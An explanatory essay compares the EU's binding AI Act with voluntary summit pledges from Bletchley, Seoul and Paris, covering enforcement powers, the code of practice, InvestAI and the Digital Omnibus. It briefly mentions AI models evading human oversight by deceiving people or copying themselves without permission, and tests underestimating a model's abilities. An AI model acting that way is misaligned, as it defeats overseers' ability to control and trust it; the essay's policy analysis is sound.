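# The European Union's binding AI Act compared with voluntary AI summit diplomacy

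## What the AI Act binds and what summit declarations promise, 2023–2024

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence and came into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces its rules for the most capable AI models and can fine companies that break them. AI summits are international meetings, first held in November 2023, where governments endorse declarations that have no legal force and companies sometimes add promises of their own. Both the Act and the summits are attempts to limit the risks of advanced AI. The EU endorsed the declarations of the first two summits before the Act came into force.

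### Von der Leyen at Bletchley Park

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, explained how she wanted international cooperation and binding law to work together. Her speech, which the Commission published as *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), began with lessons from older technologies. She drew on the history of atomic energy to argue for independent scientists who are free to call out risks. She cited aviation for its practice of making every error public and investigating it, and cybersecurity for the value of spreading warnings quickly.

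She then proposed a framework of four pillars:

- an independent scientific community with public funding and access to the best supercomputers
- internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety
- routine reporting and follow-up of every significant incident that errors or misuse cause
- an international system of alerts, fed by "trusted flaggers"

Governments could build most of this without passing a law. But von der Leyen also argued that public authorities are responsible for citizens' safety and so need binding rules and powers to intervene, "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". She compared such rules to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road without stopping it.

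The AI Act was then in its last stage of negotiation, which included talks on a European AI Office. Von der Leyen wanted this office to oversee the most advanced models, help develop testing standards, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She also wanted it to have a "global vocation", by which she meant cooperation with similar bodies abroad, including the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just set up. So she offered the law as an addition to the summits, without asking the other governments in the room to copy it.

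The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the legal definitions attached to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Under the same definition, every mention of the AI Office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission, so the office is part of the Commission and has no legal independence from it.

### What governments and companies promised

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley summit's main text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories, notably including both the United States and China, accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Their commitments were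 much more modest. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network, and each develop their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. The only date in the text is 2024, when the signatories expected to meet again.

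Leading developers also agreed with governments at Bletchley that new models should undergo independent testing before release, as Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported.

The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), together with a statement of intent on cooperation between national AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed a longer statement, which the Australian government reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers described the risks more specifically than the Bletchley signatories had, warning that a model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons,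 or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out at what level such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. China endorsed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

The most concrete promises at Seoul came from the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

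In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. In its framework, a company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, check how close its models were to them, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would also report publicly on how it was doing this, except where publication would increase the risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit.

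The promise to stop is strong on paper, but the company sets the threshold, measures its own model against it and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The commitments are explicitly voluntary, and a signatory's approach "may evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly. Like the governments' declarations, they include no penalty, and no outside body has the job of ruling on a breach, so a company that breaks its word risks criticism.

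*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit and found commitments so vague that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept them. The median framework scored about 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have reached 54%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did. The Seoul promises got companies to write policies but left the quality of those policies to each company.

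Some supporters of the commitments expected law to follow. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's announcement and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Both views are close to the one von der Leyen expressed at Bletchley.

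### The Act's rules for general-purpose models

The Act addresses many of the same issues as the voluntary Seoul commitments, but through binding law. Its rules for general-purpose AI models impose heavier duties on the most capable ones.

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

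The Act also classes some of these models as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most powerful capabilities to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online edition of the amended law, gives two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below this figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

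The 10^25 threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest. Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and may argue at the same time that the model does not belong in the class. Training compute is a practical test because a company can know the amount before the model is finished, but better algorithms can produce the same capability with less computing. The drafters therefore gave the Commission the task of adjusting the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary.

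All providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

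Providers of free and open-source models need not fulfil the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the amended wording verbatim from the consolidated law. Providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Von der Leyen's third pillar thus became a legal duty, but providers owe it to a European office rather than an international body.

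Providers may show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that do not follow it must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Articles 53 and 55 contain no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. A provider does not have to name in the law's terms a level of risk at which it will abandon a model. The power to halt one lies with the Commission, at the end of a series of steps:

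1. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can send a provider a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
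3. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has brought to light, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before each of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to take measures to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision. No summit text provides a way to make a voluntary promise enforceable.

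The Commission settled the practical details shortly before the powers took effect, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators may request the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They may also have the provider switch off logging so that it cannot watch the evaluation. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on first evidence of an infringement, before opening formal proceedings. As safeguards, providers have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can access the Commission's file.

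Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, including a start-up with almost no revenue, the maximum is €15 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

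Under the original *Article 113*, the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the fines and the Commission's other powers over providers did not begin until 2 August 2026. The Commission therefore could not enforce the duties for the first year. The European Commission used that year for what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it still describes these as its "first tool of choice" now that it has the other powers. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Act applies from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission (2025).

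The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include systems for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit, and safety components of regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the rules have been postponed and will apply only from December 2027 and August 2028.

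### Five points of comparison

The AI Act and voluntary summit diplomacy differ in whom they bind, the consequences of a breach, how fast they can change, how far they reach and how well they withstand political pressure, but the Act is not better in all five respects.

A summit text commits only its signatories, so a developer that did not take part in Seoul made no commitments there. The Act binds every provider on the EU market, with or without its agreement, but places no duty on governments outside the EU. Von der Leyen's international standards and alerts depend on those governments, and the summits were the available forum for engaging them.

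The consequences of a breach under the Act and the Seoul commitments differ most when a company withholds information. A Seoul signatory may withhold information it considers too sensitive to publish. Under the Act, a company can be fined for failing to answer a request for information, even if its model turns out to be harmless.

Summit commitments can be updated faster than the AI Act. Governments produced new texts six months after Bletchley, and a company can revise its safety framework whenever it likes. The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a shorter procedure than full legislation, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Changing the main articles requires a new law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, was fast-tracked but still took eight months from proposal to publication, according to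 the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Act and the Seoul promises are harder to compare on reach. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. A company can avoid the duties by keeping a model out of the EU. The Seoul promises have no territorial limit and cover development as well as release, so on paper they apply even to a model that is never released.

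A government that loses interest in a summit declaration can decline to endorse the next one without repealing anything, whereas weakening the AI Act requires the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states to act in public. They did so in 2026 for high-risk systems, but left the duties on general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers on schedule, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. Enforcement is easier to weaken because Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 say the Commission "may" request, evaluate, restrict and fine, but do not oblige it to. The Commission could therefore spare a company, or the company's home government, without any change to the law.

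## Von der Leyen at the Paris summit, February 2025: InvestAI and a promise to cut red tape

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. By then the AI Act was in force, and its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, had applied since 2 February. Unlike at Bletchley Park, von der Leyen had a finished law to defend, but she spent most of her speech on investment.

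### The speech of 11 February

Von der Leyen opened her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* by describing how fast AI was advancing. Companies had released three new generations of models in little over a year, she said, and some people expected models to come close to human reasoning within another year. She said past summits had focused on "laying the groundwork for AI safety" and had built a consensus that AI will be safe. This overstated the outcome of Bletchley and Seoul, where governments had agreed only that AI should be safe. She described the Paris summit as "focused on action", which mainly meant making Europe move faster.

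Von der Leyen argued that Europe was not too late, because the frontier kept moving and most industries had only begun to adopt AI. She said Europe could lead in adoption because it had industrial data and manufacturing know-how, and she also listed cross-border cooperation and open source as strengths. Public supercomputers, she said, would let start-ups compete on ideas instead of on access to chips.

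Von der Leyen brought up the AI Act once in a speech of roughly a thousand words. She said its purpose was to provide "one single set of safety rules" for 450 million people in place of 27 national regulations, and that safety was in the interest of business. She then conceded that "we have to make it easier, we have to cut red tape", but did not name a rule she would cut. Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, remarked on how rarely von der Leyen mentioned rules.

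Von der Leyen had defended binding rules at Bletchley as a matter of public safety, but in Paris she presented the Act chiefly as a convenience for companies, which would otherwise face a different law in each member state. She did not repeat any of her four pillars from 2023. She also replaced her earlier example from the history of science, atomic energy, with CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, which she cited as a model for sharing expensive equipment.

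The occasion partly explains this. She was speaking to investors and business leaders, and she had less reason to advocate for a law already in force than for one still in negotiation. But the international measures she had proposed in 2023 were still unfinished, and many of the governments she needed for them were in Paris.

### What the €200 billion consisted of

InvestAI was the main announcement of the speech, and three quarters of its €200 billion total was to come from private investors. The European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors that the American venture capital firm General Catalyst had brought together, pledged €150 billion. Von der Leyen welcomed that pledge and said that InvestAI would "top up" the sum by €50 billion. The private investors owed the EU nothing if they spent less than they had pledged, and they might have made some of the investments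 anyway.

The other quarter, €50 billion, was only partly public. *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a note from the European think tank Open Future, counted €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training AI models, as part of that sum. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) described four gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and gave no breakdown of the remaining €30 billion. The €20 billion fund was to have layers with different levels of risk and return, so that the EU budget could reduce the risk for other investors.

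InvestAI at first brought no new money into the EU budget. The Commission's initial contribution would come from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and member states could add money from their regional funds.

Von der Leyen also overstated the EU's progress on AI factories, the smaller centres attached to public supercomputers. She said the EU had "set up a record of 12 AI factories" with €10 billion of investment, and added, "This is not a promise". The day before, the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025) listed seven, selected in December 2024 and worth €1.5 billion in national and EU funds. A decision on further sites was not due until March.

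Birchard called the €200 billion pledge "thin on detail" but also quoted the technology writer Janosch Delcker, who thought it could help change Europe's position. Delcker pointed to the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which seemed to have built a competitive model with a fraction of the usual resources. DeepSeek's apparent success was encouraging for Europe, though it also cast some doubt on the need for gigafactories.

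### The gigafactories by December 2026

InvestAI, like the summit declarations, began as a promise that nobody could enforce. Before signing gigafactory contracts, the EU needed a legal basis, which it adopted in early 2026 as Regulation 2026/150. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and member states buy supercomputers, then had to run a tender. In an earlier set of answers, it gave the date as "February 2026 or later", and the tender opened on 30 July, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

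By then the plan had grown from four gigafactories to as many as seven, while the public contribution had shrunk. Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, an article for the Czech site Lupa.cz, recalled that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion. The figure was now €10 billion from EU and national budgets together, with at least €20 billion more expected from private investors. The tender has two lots, whose terms come from reports by Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*:

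| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum processors by the second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |

If the EU selects all seven gigafactories, it will contribute €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Participating states must at least match the EU's share, bringing the public total to €10 billion. Only the first €1 billion from the EU was firm. The other €4 billion depended on the EU's budget for the years after 2027, which the member states and Parliament had yet to adopt, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, also put the committed sum at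 about €1 billion, a thirtieth of the €30 billion in the headline.

The EU and the states promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, but their money does not pay for construction, so the operators must raise the capital first. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the gigafactory's computing equipment. This arrangement protects taxpayers if a project fails, but it leaves the operators to find customers for the rest of the capacity. Open Future noted that the tender lets large global cloud companies take up that capacity, on terms that may exempt their services from the gigafactories' sovereignty conditions. European public money could then support centres whose main customers are the American companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

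Much of the hardware will probably be American too. After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the equipment, according to the Commission text that CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre, republished. By the summer of 2026, The National was reporting alarm in European capitals about dependence on the United States, after the US administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models.

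The deadline for bids, originally 12 November 2026, moved several times. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission, having received no bids, first extended it to 3 December. That report appeared three weeks before the original deadline, when bidders had little reason to submit early, so the lack of bids is weak evidence that nobody was interested. EuroHPC JU (2026) then moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that the Lot 2 deadline was extended at the end of November to 30 December to help bidders prepare. Jan Kavalírek, who works on a planned Czech bid, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional.

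In early December 2026, almost 22 months after the speech, the EU had not selected any gigafactories. The Commission still expected to award contracts in early 2027 and see construction begin that year. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for starting operations. The EU did have working supercomputers, including JUPITER, which ranked among the world's ten most powerful in EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), but JUPITER came from an older programme.

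### The declaration, and why two governments refused it

About 60 countries, including France, Germany, India, Brazil and Kenya, signed the summit's declaration, as did the EU. China also signed, though it had not joined the Seoul texts. According to Birchard, the signatories called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and pledged to reduce digital divides and make AI sustainable. The declaration did not set the thresholds for severe risk that ministers at Seoul had hoped to work out by then.

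The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit declaration. The British government objected that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The American objection was the opposite, judging by Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He told foreign governments that "America cannot and will not accept" their "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. His European examples were the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the EU's data protection law. The AI Act was an obvious further target, since most of the leading general-purpose models were American.

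Neither government lost anything by refusing to sign. American companies that sold in the EU could not opt out of the AI Act, so the Trump administration could help them only by persuading the EU to weaken the law or enforce it gently.

### Lighter rules and the withdrawn liability proposal

Like von der Leyen, French president Emmanuel Macron promised simpler rules in Paris, saying that Europe had to simplify and "resynchronise" with the rest of the world. He told French regional newspapers that having either no rules or too many would be dangerous. Just before the summit, he had announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment in France.

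Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised to apply the EU's digital rules in a business-friendly way. She was also due to speak about the code of practice for general-purpose models, which was still in draft. Previewing her visit, the Commission stressed that the code "does not add any new obligations" and would only explain existing ones. The Commission was defending the Act as much as making a concession, because all the Act's duties stayed in place.

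On 11 February, the day of von der Leyen's speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that planned to withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive. The directive would have helped people who sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm.

The work programme gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states. Virkkunen gave the Financial Times a different reason that week, saying the EU wanted to cut bureaucracy and become more competitive. She denied that the EU was giving in to Donald Trump or American technology companies.

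The withdrawal still left victims a remedy. A separate 2024 directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage, but not harms such as discrimination by a hiring system. The withdrawn proposal could have made claims for those harms easier.

### Did the EU yield to pressure?

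Stieffatre reported in *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* that von der Leyen appeared only minutes after Vance finished speaking, so his attack on European regulation came too late to have prompted a prepared speech. This timing weakens the interpretation that the EU gave way to Washington and to industry that week, although the order of events seems to support it, since von der Leyen promised to cut red tape after Vance's attack and the Commission then dropped a law that many companies disliked.

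The policy also predated the summit. Setting up AI factories had been a goal for the first 100 days of von der Leyen's second term, according to Stieffatre. That term began in December 2024, before Trump took office. The Commission had also promised simplification in its Competitiveness Compass, an economic plan of 29 January 2025. The most direct test of American influence was whether the Act's duties on general-purpose models would start on time, and they did, in August 2025.

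Pressure from industry is easier to document. Birchard noted that DigitalEurope, a technology lobby group in Brussels, had warned in 2024 that complex regulation was driving companies to other markets. The Commission also needed companies to supply most of its €200 billion, which gave them influence over the rules. Some people in Brussels privately told Birchard that being kind to big technology companies might win favour with Trump during a trade dispute. That could affect how strictly the Commission enforces the Act. Carla Hustedt of Germany's Mercator Foundation feared that talk against regulation might lead the EU to stop taking implementation seriously.

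The alternative explanation is that the EU kept its law and added the investment that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had urged in his September 2024 report on competitiveness. This fits the dates better, because the Commission did not propose changing the AI Act in Paris, and Draghi had already called for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year across the European economy. But he had also criticised how the EU regulates technology, counting about 100 technology laws and 270 regulators, so following his advice meant lighter rules as well as more money. The promise to cut red tape was part of the same programme.

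The EU moved faster on cutting red tape than on investment. By August 2026 it had postponed the Act's high-risk rules by law but was still waiting for bids in its gigafactory tender.

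## The code of practice and the simplification of the Act, 2025 to mid-2026

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it does not define a good evaluation or an acceptable level of risk. The code of practice fills in that detail. While experts were drafting the code, companies and the US government pressed the Commission to weaken it, and a group of European firms asked the Commission to pause the Act itself. The Commission refused and published the code in July 2025. Four months later it proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems.

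### How the code works

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. The process took about nine months and included several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and researchers. Yoshua Bengio, who had said that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul commitments, chaired one of the working groups on safety and security.

The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

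- Transparency: a standard form on which providers document their models.
- Copyright: steps towards a policy that complies with EU copyright law, such as reducing the risk that a model's output infringes someone's rights.
- Safety and security: practices for managing systemic risk, which matter only to providers of the most advanced models.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

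A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The Commission says this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Smaller fines are plausible because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a penalty. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

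According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must demonstrate compliance by other means. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code, and warned that the company might receive more requests for information.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Nine of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had therefore signed that chapter. Meta and China's Zhipu.ai were among the seven that had not.

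### One duty under both routes

Both the Seoul commitments and the code include a duty to write a safety framework and act on it. A company might have to act on its framework if, for example, it suspects that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company sets its own threshold for this risk and promises not to develop or deploy the model if no safeguard can keep the risk below it. According to the text archived by AGORA, the company should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and give examples of intolerable situations.

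The code adopts this structure and makes it more specific. The company cannot leave out biological weapons, because they belong to one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, and leave a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and users can get around safeguards.

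The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The code contains a version of the Seoul promise to stop, which Articles 53 and 55 lack.

The two routes differ more in what happens once the company has a framework:

| | Seoul commitments | Safety and security chapter |
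|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The Paris summit of February 2025 | Four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Who reads the framework | The public; home governments may see confidential details | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days; the public sees a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Incident reports | None required | To the AI Office within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
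| Penalty for failure | None | A fine for breaching the Act, from August 2026 |

The company must also give the AI Office a model report by the time of release, a duty that ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as especially notable. In the report, the company justifies its decision to proceed, describes the conditions under which that justification would fail, and supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to check whether the results support the company's conclusion. The company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has submitted an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

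One advantage of the Seoul commitments is that signatories promised a public framework, which journalists and researchers can criticise, whereas much of what companies send the AI Office stays confidential.

### The dispute over the code, March to August 2025

By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had dropped the numerical performance indicators planned earlier and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final version contained ten, though the lower number alone does not show that the duties became lighter.

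Civil society groups objected that the third draft left companies too free to ignore risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The final text partly addressed this objection by requiring signatories to consider such risks through a structured process, but each signatory still decides for itself whether they are systemic. The US government, by contrast, opposed the code in a letter that its mission to the EU sent to the Commission in April.

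The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the Commission missed it by more than two months. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called in a letter for a two-year pause in key parts of the Act. The code was still unpublished, and the duties on general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August. The letter came from the European AI Champions Initiative, which had pledged €150 billion at the Paris summit. On 4 July, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out a pause or a grace period.

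The Commission published the code on 10 July. Henna Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and invited all providers to sign, ASIS International reported. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes the company as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed but said it was worried about innovation. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. On 1 August the Commission confirmed the code as an official way to demonstrate compliance. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

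The companies' best argument was that they had too little time to prepare. They received the final code 23 days before the duties began, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, later acknowledged that the delays to the standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Meta's complaint that the code went beyond the Act also has some basis. The code commits signatories to forecast future capabilities and to give outside evaluators free access to the versions of a model that have the fewest safeguards, and Article 55 mentions neither. Meta could avoid these commitments by not signing, though the Commission would still expect it to manage the same risks.

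The burden on the largest developers was probably smaller than the dispute suggested. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies had already published about their practices. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant statements from at least five companies. These statements do not prove that the companies do what they describe, but they make it harder to argue that the measures are unworkable.

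Civil society groups worried mainly that companies would judge their own risks in private, and a pause would have removed even the duty to explain those judgements to a regulator. The Commission argued that the dates were already law, and that companies had helped to write the code and would gain certainty from it. It also could not suspend the Act on its own, since changing the dates required the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. Companies had more time than the refusal implied, because the Commission could not fine them until August 2026 and the AI Office accepted that signatories might need time to put some measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity.

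### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave industry part of the delay it had asked for. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The member states adopted it in the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

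The rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, they moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay will also exempt more systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

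Lawmakers also softened the duty to train staff in AI and took most machinery out of the Act's direct scope. Machinery makers will instead follow AI rules that the Commission must add to the separate machinery law.

The Omnibus also amended the Act to prohibit, from 2 December 2026, "nudifier" tools, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for these purposes. It also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The Parliament had made the ban on nudifiers a key part of its negotiating position.

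The Omnibus does not amend Articles 53 or 55, so the duties on general-purpose models did not change, but it widens the AI Office's powers. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can inspect business premises in the EU, demand access and impose daily penalties until a company complies. Lawmakers required in the Act that the office receive adequate resources, but left the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

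In a less visible change, the Commission lost the power to approve a code by implementing act, a formal decision that would have given the code general validity across the EU. Lawmakers explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies. Companies can still use the July 2025 code, but it cannot gain more legal force through such a decision.

The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation. That is fair for general-purpose models, but people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan will wait at least 16 months longer for protections the EU had already promised them.

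### A voluntary code inside a binding law

Critics can argue that the Act is, in practice, little firmer than a summit pledge. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that signs still sets its own risk tiers, tests its own model and writes the report. The frameworks that companies published after Seoul were poor, which is a reason to distrust this arrangement. The code calls for outside evaluators, but a company need not give them access to a released model if it considers the model as safe as one already assessed.

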